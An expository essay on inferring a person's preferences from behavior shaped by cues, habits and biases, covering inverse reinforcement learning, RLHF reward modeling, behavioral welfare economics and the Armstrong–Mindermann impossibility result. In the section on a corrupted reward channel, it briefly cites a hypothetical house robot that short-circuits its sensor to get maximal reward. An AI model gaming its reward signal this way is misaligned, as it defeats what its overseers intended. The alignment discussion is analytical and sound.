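# Inferring a person's goals from behavior shaped by impulses, habits and biases

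## The inference problem and its terms

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to a tax or a price, cognitive scientists study how ordinary people infer one another's preferences, and software companies use it to decide which posts or products to show. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two large applications. One team estimated what Danish car buyers want under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used the estimates to predict the effects of tax rates Denmark had never tried. Another team learned travelers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

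Both applications assume that people mostly choose what they prefer. That is probably close enough to true for a driver picking a road, but it is much less reliable for someone trying to stop smoking. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) mention a person who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. They note that a model could predict this person's behavior well and still fail to identify what the person values.

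### A smoker and her cues

Suppose a researcher observes such a smoker on many occasions when she could smoke. She smokes 73% of the time when a cue is present, such as a lighter on the table or a friend who is smoking, and 27% of the time when there is no cue. In nine of ten surveys over the same period, she says that she wants to quit. The researcher has to infer what she prefers from these observations.

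The numbers are fictional and keep the arithmetic simple, but real smokers look roughly like this. In the United States, 67.7% of adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried within the past year, while only 8.8% had recently succeeded, according to *Adult Smoking Cessation* (2024), a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. As for the cues, the smoker's odds of lighting up are about 7.3 times as high with one as without. Perski, Kwasnicka and colleagues (2023), in *Within‐person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers*, pooled studies that repeatedly asked people in the middle of a quit attempt what was going on around them and whether they had smoked. Environmental and social cues went with 4.53 times the odds of a lapse. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.02 to 10.16, so the fictional smoker is on the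 high side but inside it. (Perski and colleagues put reduced confidence in their estimates because many of the studies were of low quality.)

### From rewards to choices and back

The usual formal setting is a *Markov decision process*, which describes someone who moves through a series of situations and acts in each. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance of each next state $s'$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. If yesterday's cigarettes increase the smoker's craving, the craving has to be part of the state. For now, two states (cue, no cue) and two actions (smoke, abstain) are enough.

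A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state, with higher numbers for what the person prefers. Economists call it utility. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The researcher can observe the smoker's policy, which is the 73% and the 27%, but nobody observes her reward function.

Actions also have later consequences, and *discounting* makes these count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so that with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full size. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on:

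$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The value of taking one particular action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

For the smoker, $Q$ covers both the pleasure of this cigarette and whatever it does to her lungs and her quit attempt.

Getting from a policy back to rewards requires an assumption about how the rewards led to the policy in the first place. This assumption is the *behavior model*. The simplest one has the person always take the action with the highest $Q$, and the smoker refutes it immediately, because she does different things in the same state. The standard replacement is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

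$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes closer to always taking the best action. With two actions, the formula turns around easily:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{smoke} \mid s)}{\pi(\text{abstain} \mid s)} = \beta\,\big[Q(s,\text{smoke}) - Q(s,\text{abstain})\big]$$

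For the smoker's numbers, with $\beta = 1$, the left side is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, almost exactly $+1$, when a cue is present and $-1$ when it is absent. So she prefers smoking by one unit when a lighter is on the table and abstaining by one unit when it is in a drawer. A different positive $\beta$ would rescale both numbers without changing their signs.

Pooling all the occasions to estimate a single preference makes things worse, because the estimate then depends on how often she meets her smoking friends. If those cues are present half the time, she smokes on 50% of occasions overall and appears indifferent. If they are present 80% of the time, she smokes on about 64% of occasions and appears to prefer smoking by 0.57. If they are present 20% of the time, she appears to prefer abstaining by the same amount.

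*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the general version of this calculation: inferring a reward function from observed sequences of states and actions. In its Bayesian form, one starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, computes the policy that the behavior model attaches to it, and raises or lowers its probability according to how well that policy predicts what the person did:

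$$P(r \mid \text{data}) \propto P(r)\prod_i \pi_r(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Structural econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates the preferences and beliefs behind behavior, solves the same problem under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust show that its usual assumptions lead to the same formula for choice probabilities. In economists' models, however, the person always picks the best option, and the choices look random only because the analyst cannot see everything the person sees.

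*Reward modeling* starts from comparisons instead of sequences of actions. It is a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chat assistants, in which people look at two responses and mark the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a model that gives each response a score. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry* model:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{\exp(r(a))}{\exp(r(a)) + \exp(r(b))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(a)-r(b)))}$$

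Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of $-\ln P(\text{winner} \succ \text{loser})$, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes as the default objective for this kind of data. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the scores' absolute level, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

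Bradley–Terry is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta = 1$. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) generalize this connection in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* by treating demonstrations, comparisons and even switching a robot off as choices that a person makes, often implicitly, in light of a reward function. The smoker's surveys could be read the same way, with nine answers out of ten in favor of quitting giving a difference of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. This 2.2 isn't comparable to the 1 from her behavior, because quitting for good and skipping one cigarette are different options, and people may answer surveys more or less noisily than they smoke. But her survey answers favor quitting, which agrees with her behavior without cues and conflicts with her behavior around them.

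### Why systematic error is worse than noise

All these formulas account for mistakes only through $\beta$, which represents slips that are independent from one occasion to the next. The effect of such slips averages out over many occasions. Suppose the smoker prefers abstaining by one unit but smokes on 27% of occasions through random slips. A researcher who watches ten occasions has about a 3% chance of seeing her smoke on most of them and drawing the wrong conclusion. With a hundred occasions, the chance is below one in a million.

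Smoking in response to a cue does not average out with more data. A thousand more occasions with a lighter on the table would bring about 730 more cigarettes, and the estimate would narrow around $+1$. If the cue leads her to act against her preference, more data makes the researcher more certain of the wrong answer. Evans and colleagues make the general point that when someone repeatedly fails to choose a preferred option because of a systematic bias, an observer who allows only for random error may conclude that the person never preferred it.

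Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, define systematic suboptimality as deviations from the best behavior that are consistent over time instead of independent. Their example is a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. Given that the person wants a short walk, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B for day five with high confidence, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan improve the prediction by assuming that people pick a whole policy and stick with it, which makes route A likely. However, their method starts from a known reward function. An observer who had to infer the reward from those four walks could equally well conclude that the person likes route A.

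The mistake can grow as observations accumulate. Steinhardt and Evans show this in an essay on misspecification, the mismatch between an assumed behavior model and the process that produced the behavior. They simulate a procrastinator named Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Under a model with only Boltzmann noise, someone who cared about the task would have started right away, so every idle day is evidence that she doesn't care. After six days, the model puts very high probability on the task being worth less to her than the effort. When Alice finally does the work, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because the only explanation left under this model is that her choices were extremely noisy. A second model that also includes hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias, never assigns high probability to her not caring.

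No choice of $\beta$ solves this problem for the smoker. If abstaining is better for her whether or not a cue is present, any $\beta$ above zero makes abstaining more likely than smoking, and $\beta = 0$ makes the two equally likely, so no setting produces 73% smoking. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports simulations that compared fixing $\beta$ at 1, fitting it to the person, and using an exact model of the person's bias. Fitting $\beta$ helped, but could not always reproduce systematically biased behavior.

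Another option is to vary $\beta$ from one choice to the next. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a language model to estimate how likely each comparison was to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowered $\beta$ for the suspicious ones so that they counted for less. The resulting models favored unbiased answers more often, even though biased labels outnumbered correct ones three to one in the training data. However, the method relied on the language model's judgments, which came from outside the comparison data, and the test questions had a correct or least biased answer to check against. We have no such answer for the smoker. Lowering $\beta$ for the occasions with a cue would suggest that she prefers to abstain, while lowering it for the other occasions would suggest that she prefers to smoke.

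Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues more broadly in an essay on goal inference that people are not rational agents with some noise added, and that the standard of "more accurate models are better" doesn't show how to separate the good part of human decisions from the bad. For example, a perfect predictor of the smoker would reproduce both the 73% and the 27%, but its accuracy would not help determine which of the two contains the mistake.

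### Impulses, habits, biases and kinds of wanting

Several different processes could explain the 73%. An *impulse* is a sudden pull to approach or consume something, which a person may act on before weighing the consequences. A *habit* is a response that a familiar context triggers and that persists when the person no longer values its outcome. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* that cognitive neuroscientists commonly define habits as automatic behaviors driven by stimuli rather than by a current goal. Goal-directed action, by contrast, typically changes when the value of the outcome changes, according to Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) in *The evaluation of devaluation*. If the smoker lights up with her morning coffee out of habit, she may keep doing so after she has stopped getting anything from cigarettes. A *bias* is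 a systematic tendency to judge or choose in a way that doesn't serve one's own preferences. Present bias, the extra weight that people put on immediate outcomes, matters most for her. She may plan on Sunday to skip Monday's cigarettes and then smoke them.

The word "wanting" can also refer to two different things. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, separates *cognitive desire*, which is wanting in the ordinary sense, from *incentive salience*, which he writes as "wanting" in quotation marks. A cognitive desire has a goal that the person can represent, and beliefs about how to reach it guide the person's actions. Incentive salience is a motivational pull that reward cues trigger through dopamine-related brain systems. Both differ from *liking*, which is the pleasure taken in the reward when it arrives. Ordinarily the three go together, and "wanting" adds urgency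 to what a person already desires. In addiction they can separate. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe intense urges to take a drug that persist despite a sincere desire to quit, and even when the person no longer expects to like it much. Incentive salience is also one source of impulses, since it makes objects attract attention and can trigger approach toward them, as *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (2019) explains.

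On this account, the smoker has a cognitive desire to quit, the lighter triggers "wanting", and the 27% is the better guide to her goals. But a more ordinary account also fits. Maybe she enjoys a cigarette more in company, and a lighter on the table saves her the trouble of finding one. Then the cues change the value of smoking or how much effort it takes, and the 73% is a sensible response to circumstances. Both accounts predict the same behavior on every occasion the researcher has seen. The surveys support the first account if one trusts her statements over her behavior.

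The researcher first has to decide which of the person's preferences to recover. She then has to ask how much unlimited data on the person's choices could reveal about those preferences, both when the behavior model is unknown and when it is known and correct. After that, it makes sense to model particular causes of the behavior, namely changing plans and changing circumstances, temptation, cue-triggered "wanting", and habit. If nobody knows which bias is at work, she may be able to learn it from data, at the risk of assuming the wrong one. The same difficulties arise on a larger scale in the logs of feeds and chat assistants. The remaining steps are to add evidence other than choices, such as stated preferences and commitments, and to check which conclusions hold under different assumptions.

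## Deciding which preferences to recover

A researcher who wants to infer someone's preferences has to choose a target. For the smoker, it could be the preferences her choices reveal, those of her far-sighted self, those she has when no cue is present, what she will enjoy, or what she would endorse on reflection. These targets give different answers about whether she wants the next cigarette, and a longer record of her smoking won't show which target is right.

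### Five candidate targets

Economists usually begin with *revealed preference*, the assumption that people prefer what they choose. If a smoker smokes around cues and abstains otherwise, then that is what she prefers, and there is nothing further to discover. The main attraction of this approach is that nobody overrules her. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest that choices may deserve respect simply because they are the person's own, whatever lies behind them. But people sometimes choose what they plainly don't want. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Revealed preference would imply that these visitors prefer to walk in front of cars.

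The smoker's far-sighted self plans on Sunday to skip Monday's cigarettes. Economists who study present bias often take such plans as the standard, because a choice made well ahead of the reward doesn't trigger the lapse in self-control. By this standard she prefers to abstain, whether or not there is a lighter on the table. But a planner can misjudge rewards too. Some people would say we appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualize it from a distance. Someone who turns down every dessert and late night for forty years may be following a consistent plan that makes their life joyless.

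Her preferences without cues are a separate target, since she can make far-sighted plans while a friend smokes beside her and be short-sighted in an empty room. If cues distort her choices, it makes sense to look at the choices she makes without them, which favor abstaining. But people in a calm state can misjudge what they will want in another state. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even for the same delivery time. Hunger may have distorted the afternoon choices, but if the snack is due to arrive in the late afternoon, the hungry chooser may know better what it will be like to want one. Likewise, a patient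 who feels fine today may misjudge how much pain relief to ask for after next week's operation.

One could also set her choices aside and ask what she will enjoy. In addiction, "wanting" can outlast liking, so smoking a lot is weak evidence that she still enjoys cigarettes. If she does, this target counts that pleasure in favor of smoking and weighs it against how she will feel later. But people also care about things other than their own enjoyment, and this target leaves those out. Someone who sits up all night with a dying friend would not trade it for a pleasant evening. Enjoyment is also hard to measure, because how satisfied people say they are with their lives depends on what they happen to be thinking about.

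One option is to recover the preferences a person would endorse on reflection, which gives her the last word on her own motives. By this standard, a smoker who favors quitting in nine of ten surveys probably prefers to quit. But if she answered those nine at her kitchen table and the tenth outside a bar with friends, her answers may depend on cues as much as her smoking does. People can also reflectively endorse avoiding things that others have taught them to feel guilty about. A man brought up to think dancing is sinful may sincerely endorse never dancing, and it's not obvious that he is better off for it.

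### Addiction as a rational plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions usually result from consistent, forward-looking choice. If they are right, the preferences we might try to recover differ much less from one another, because the smoker's choices carry out her long-term plan and need no correction.

In their model, a person's utility at each moment is $u(y,c,S)$, where $c$ is smoking, $y$ is other consumption, and $S$ is a stock that past smoking builds up. Leaving out anything she spends on treatment, the stock changes according to

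$$\dot S = c - \delta S$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which the effects of past smoking wear off. For a harmful good, a larger stock lowers utility. It also raises the value of one more cigarette, and this second effect drives the addiction.

Suppose that an evening is worth 0 to a nonsmoker without a cigarette and 1 with one, while for a smoker it is worth −6 without and −2 with. A cigarette adds 4 units for the smoker and only 1 for the nonsmoker, although the smoker is worse off with a cigarette than the nonsmoker is without one. If the money spent on each cigarette and the future harm from it total 3 units, the smoker should smoke and the nonsmoker should abstain.

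The future cost also tends to rise with the stock, so this effect alone isn't enough for addiction. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if smoking more now leads her to smoke more later. In the quadratic version of their model, this happens when

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the rate at which she discounts the future, $\alpha_{cS}$ measures how strongly past smoking raises the value of present smoking, and $-\alpha_{SS}$ measures how quickly an additional unit of stock becomes more harmful. People who discount the future more are therefore more prone to harmful addictions. If the left side is large enough, there is a tipping point above which consumption climbs and below which it falls to zero. This would explain why few people smoke only a little, and why people end strong addictions by going cold turkey. Røgeberg (2020) points out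 in *Addiction Classics* that the theory also implies that addiction needs no more attention from governments than any other consumption choice.

*Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* estimated demand for cigarettes from interviews with American adults, and its results supported the view that smokers take the future into account. But the standard test was too easy to pass. It checks whether present consumption rises with both past and future consumption, which also happens when people simply buy about the same amount every month. Auld and Grootendorst, in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, found that milk, eggs and oranges also passed, and that milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes. Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, fixed the test by replacing future consumption with future prices. On the same Canadian data, cigarettes passed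 and the groceries failed.

So smokers probably do look ahead. The more serious problem for Becker and Murphy is that their model assumes consumers are time-consistent, so they carry out their plans unless they learn something new. A first failed attempt to quit might teach a smoker that quitting is harder than she expected, but that explanation is less plausible for someone who makes the same plan every Sunday and breaks it every Monday. Most American smokers want to quit, but few succeed in a given year. Repairing the test doesn't solve this problem. Dragone and Raggi note that a version of the model with present bias has solutions of the same form, so no sharp test can separate the two. The evidence that smokers anticipate price changes therefore fits both a smoker who is content with her plan and one who looks ahead but can't stick to it.

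### Ranking only what she never reverses

Bernheim and Rangel take the conflict among her choices as given and rank options only where the choices agree. They describe each *choice situation* by a menu $X$ and an *ancillary condition* $d$, which is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that the analyst doesn't count as part of what the person gets. Typical examples are the time of the choice or which option the form presents as the default. Let $C(X,d)$ be the options the person is willing to choose in that situation, and let $G$ be the set of situations that the analyst accepts as guidance. The *unambiguous choice relation* $P^*$ is then:

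$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d)\in G \text{ with } x,y \in X$$

In words, $x$ ranks above $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking has no cycles and that it ranks more pairs of options than any other relation that never overrules a choice within $G$.

It ranks very few of the smoker's options. If she never pays the higher of two prices for the same pack, the cheaper pack ranks above the more expensive one. But she sometimes smokes and sometimes abstains, so neither smoking nor abstaining ranks above the other. Both count as optimal, and no intervention could count as improving on either.

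Dropping the occasions with a cue from $G$ isn't enough on its own, because she still smokes on 27% of the others and "never" allows no exceptions. The researcher must first treat the less frequent choice in each condition as a slip, as the Boltzmann model does. The smoker then counts as always smoking around cues and always abstaining without them. Her inferred preference now depends entirely on which occasions the researcher excludes. Excluding those with cues puts abstaining on top, and excluding those without cues puts smoking on top.

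It isn't clear whether a cue is an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision for the smoker. A friend's company would, so smoking with a friend and smoking alone could count as different options, and she could choose one and refuse the other without contradiction. If a lighter draws her attention while she decides, that effect is part of the act of choosing and would count as ancillary. Craving is harder to classify, because Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as a state that changes what food is worth to a person, and one could say the same of craving.

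Their preferred reason for excluding a situation is evidence that the person misperceived the options or their consequences. Suppose someone chooses one option when he hears both options described, and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark or that he is blind, we should trust the first choice. In their earlier work on addiction, they argue on neuroscientific grounds that drug cues distort the forecast of a drug's value, which would justify setting aside choices made around cues.

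Other grounds are weaker. The researcher could ask the smoker on Sunday which of her choices should count, but Sunday is already at a distance from the cigarette, and whether to trust choices made at a distance is the point in dispute. Asking her which kind of Sunday answer should count raises the same question again. Going with whatever she does most often also fails, because the result would again depend on how often she meets her smoking friends, and she may think most clearly in a rare situation. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue for starting from a model of how the inconsistent choices arise. Such a model gives the researcher more to work with but adds assumptions that may be wrong.

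### The objection to an inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues use the name *preference purification* for treating inconsistent choices as errors and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without those errors. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who advocate "nudging" people toward better choices, describe the error-free chooser as someone with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this amounts to assuming a rational agent inside the person, surrounded by a faulty psychological shell that keeps the agent's consistent preferences from guiding behavior. Psychologists can explain why people take the food a cafeteria puts at the front of the counter without assuming a hidden, consistent preference that the display distorts.

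The argument depends on a thought experiment about Joe, who takes cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is there. If he had Einstein's intelligence, a perfect memory and Gandhi's self-control, but the same feelings, he would know what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he will still feel drawn to whatever is in front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choices could therefore remain inconsistent even without any errors, so an inconsistent choice isn't necessarily an error.

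If the smoker is like Joe, a researcher who reports her "true" preference has made it up. But the smoker may not be much like Joe. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. They also allow that it may be reasonable to model a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as two interacting systems.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a person's underlying preference without assuming an inner agent. In his view, if Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he prefers fruit. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a rejoinder to Hausman, describes a Joe who also values small pleasures and thinks that one can be too much a slave to resolutions. This Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might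 have regretted the fruit if he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for cake. Asking which Joe is the true one doesn't help if his answer depends on his situation. This argument works well for cake, which Joe could plausibly regret either eating or skipping. Whether it works for the smoker is partly an empirical question. If she often regrets the cigarettes she smoked and hardly ever the ones she skipped, Hausman's reply has more force.

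Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers the criticism as Sugden developed it in a later book. He counts only mistakes of fact and logic as errors, and leaves alone people's judgments about what matters to them. In one example, Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers that it contains bananas. It contains pears, and if she had looked, she would have taken the red box, which contains apples. Sugden grants that correcting Norma's choice may be unobjectionable, and that the unambiguous choice relation involves no inner agent until the analyst starts excluding choices. He objects to harder cases, such as an experiment that Bernheim helped run. People valued the same investment twice, once from its final payout and once from its rate of return, and the researchers distrusted the second valuation if the person didn't understand compound interest. Sugden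 replies that both are ordinary ways to describe an investment, and that people without financial training may not reason by working out a payout and then discounting it.

Thoma (2020) also defends Bernheim and Rangel's framework. She understands purified preferences as those a person would reach by reasoning well from what currently matters to them. Sugden replies that what matters to a person may vary with context too. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to a choice between two axioms. One requires the preferences that count for welfare to be independent of context, and the other gives authority to the consumer's own judgment.

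Bernheim's restriction may not cover the smoker, who knows what is in the pack. To exclude her choices around cues as factual errors, the researcher would have to show that the lighter makes her misjudge something, such as how much she will enjoy the cigarette. But she can "want" a cigarette without expecting to enjoy it much, so her forecast may be accurate and the cue may still make her smoke. Bernheim and Rangel would also consider impairments that stop people from doing what they desire, but to use that ground the researcher would have to know what she desires, which is what the researcher set out to infer.

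### Modeling values instead

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences are the wrong thing to recover. A preference ordering can reflect addiction, impulse and social pressure as well as what a person cares about, and it cannot represent her reasons. In its view, attempts to fix this, including excluding choices made under ancillary conditions, borrow ideas about human flourishing or authenticity from outside the preference framework.

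They propose *thick models of value*. These structured representations constrain what can count as a value, as a grammar constrains what can count as a sentence, but leave open which values a person should hold. Such a model would separate values like love or responsibility from passing tastes and addictions, and record how one value supports another. For the smoker, it might record that she wants to be healthy so she can see her children grow up, and that she values the company of the friends she smokes with. An assistant with this information could suggest ways to see her friends without smoking. The scores of +1 and −1 don't include it.

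Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It too requires an outside judgment, because someone has to write the grammar. If the smoker says she values the cigarette itself, as one of life's small pleasures, the rules for what counts as a value will determine whether the model records a value or an addiction.

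## Why behavior alone fits every set of preferences

Choosing among these targets required some judgment from outside the record of the smoker's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a complete record wouldn't make such judgment unnecessary. Alignment researchers still accept the result. For instance, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite it as one reason why human values are so hard to specify.

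### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann give the researcher the best behavioral data imaginable. The researcher knows the person's whole policy, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. The remaining task is to split the policy into a reward function and a behavior model, which they call a *planner*. A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. A *decomposition* of a policy $\pi$ is any pair $(p,R)$ for which

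$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ makes $(p,R)$ a decomposition of $\pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Then $p(R)=\pi$, so $(p,R)$ is a decomposition of $\pi$.

This planner ignores the reward, but planners that respond to rewards work too. Let $p$ act optimally for every reward function except $R$, and let it return $\pi$ when given $R$. That planner is almost always rational, and the pair $(p, R)$ still fits the behavior. Behavior cannot narrow down the reward function unless something else limits the planner. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward function is an average over planners, which is undefined without a prior probability for each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that one cannot derive an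 "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a simple machine with the same problem. It presses one button repeatedly until an observer flips a switch, then presses a second button until the observer flips the switch again. We know its entire program, but not what it prefers. Perhaps it prefers the first button, and the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may instead prefer the second, and the switch frees it from annoying social obligations. Or perhaps it always does what it prefers, and the switch changes which button it enjoys. A lighter on the table could affect a smoker in any of these ways.

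### Five readings of one smoker

The theorem concerns policies without randomness, so suppose now that the smoker always smokes when a cue is present and never otherwise. The sensible reading is that she prefers to abstain whether or not a cue is present, but cues make her smoke anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build three other decompositions, which they call degenerate, from the policy itself.

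One combines the *indifferent planner*, which returns $\pi$ for every reward function, with a reward of zero for everything. Another uses the *greedy planner* $p_g$, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that pays 1 for whatever the person does:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The greedy planner then picks $\pi(s)$ in every state, as required. To get the remaining one, define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so that $-p$ treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward. The two minus signs cancel:

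$$-p_g(-R_\pi) = p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$$

The same trick works on any decomposition, including the sensible one, and gives a sign-flipped partner with the opposite preferences.

| Reading | Reward function | Planner | Reward she gets with a cue | Reward she gets without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | +1 for abstaining, −1 for smoking | Picks the better action, except that a cue makes her smoke | −1 | +1 |
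| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Smokes with a cue and abstains without, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | +1 for smoking with a cue or abstaining without, 0 otherwise | Picks the better action | +1 | +1 |
| Negated greedy | −1 for smoking with a cue or abstaining without, 0 otherwise | Picks the worse action | −1 | −1 |
| Sign-flipped | −1 for abstaining, +1 for smoking | Picks the worse action, except that a cue makes her smoke | +1 | −1 |

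All five readings predict the same behavior, and not all of the strange ones are absurd. The greedy reading is revealed preference, and it is correct if cigarettes are better in company. The sign-flipped reading resembles the result of Bernheim and Rangel's method when the researcher discards the occasions without a cue. On this reading, she would like to smoke, but something stops her when she is alone.

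The differences between these readings matter once somebody acts on one of them. Suppose an assistant decides whether to leave a lighter on the table. Removing it improves her result by 2 under the sensible reading, worsens it by 2 under the sign-flipped reading, and makes no difference under the other three.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics. One could theorize that tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could change how probable this theory is relative to Einstein's, but either works equally well for making predictions. Observation can't change the relative probability of two readings of the smoker either, but in that case it matters which one we use. One commenter on the essay describes someone who drinks coffee every morning and never takes heroin. An AI system might conclude that drinking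 coffee is a mistake, but it might equally conclude that avoiding heroin is the mistake, since people who try heroin tend to act as if they want more.

A reward function can be dangerous even if it is wrong in only some cases. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with four possible switch settings. The controller's reward function matches its operators' preferences on three of them but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash.

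### How much a helper could lose

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) puts a lower bound on the damage possible when a robot's reward signal is unreliable. For example, a house robot might learn that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same bound to human behavior, which they treat as a corrupted signal of what a person wants.

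The *regret* of a helper who follows policy $\rho$ is the best achievable value minus the value that $\rho$ achieves:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\rho,R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\rho}$$

If every reward function remains possible, then for any $\rho$

$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\rho,R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\rho',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\rho',R)$$

Whatever the helper does, there is a reward function under which its regret, the gap between the best achievable value and the value it achieves, is at least half the worst possible regret. The proof pairs each reward function $R$ with its opposite, which is $-R$ when rewards run from −1 to 1. The worst possible regret is $M-m$, where $M$ and $m$ are the best and worst achievable values under the $R$ with the widest gap between them. If the helper's policy achieves $v$ under this $R$, its regret is $M-v$. Under $-R$, the same policy achieves $-v$ and the best achievable value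 is $-m$, so its regret is $v-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.

An assistant that decides what to do about the lighter by tossing a coin reaches this limit. Its expected regret is 1 under both the sensible and the sign-flipped reading, half the worst possible regret of 2. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem. In its example, a helper can do no better than alternate between two states, so it loses half of the attainable value either way.

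This is a worst case, though. Someone who thinks the sign-flipped reading is very unlikely can remove the lighter and expect to do well. But that confidence can't come from her behavior, and it is hard to say where else it could come from.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest among explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K_L(x)$, the length in bits of the shortest program in a computer language $L$ that outputs $x$. A simplicity prior gives each decomposition a weight proportional to $2^{-K_L}$, so each additional bit of complexity halves its probability.

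Start with the simplest decomposition of the smoker's policy, whatever that is. A program that writes out $p$ and $R$ needs one more instruction, "apply $p$ to $R$", to write out the policy. From the policy, a few more lines produce any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy one, for instance, needs a loop that finds the highest-scoring action and a rule that scores 1 for whatever the policy does. So for every decomposition $(p,R)$, including the simplest,

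$$K_L(p_g, R_\pi) \le K_L(p,R) + c$$

where $c$ covers the extra instructions. The same holds for the other two degenerate pairs. Flipping both signs is a short instruction as well, and flipping them twice restores the original, so the complexities of a pair and its sign-flipped partner differ by at most $c$ in either direction.

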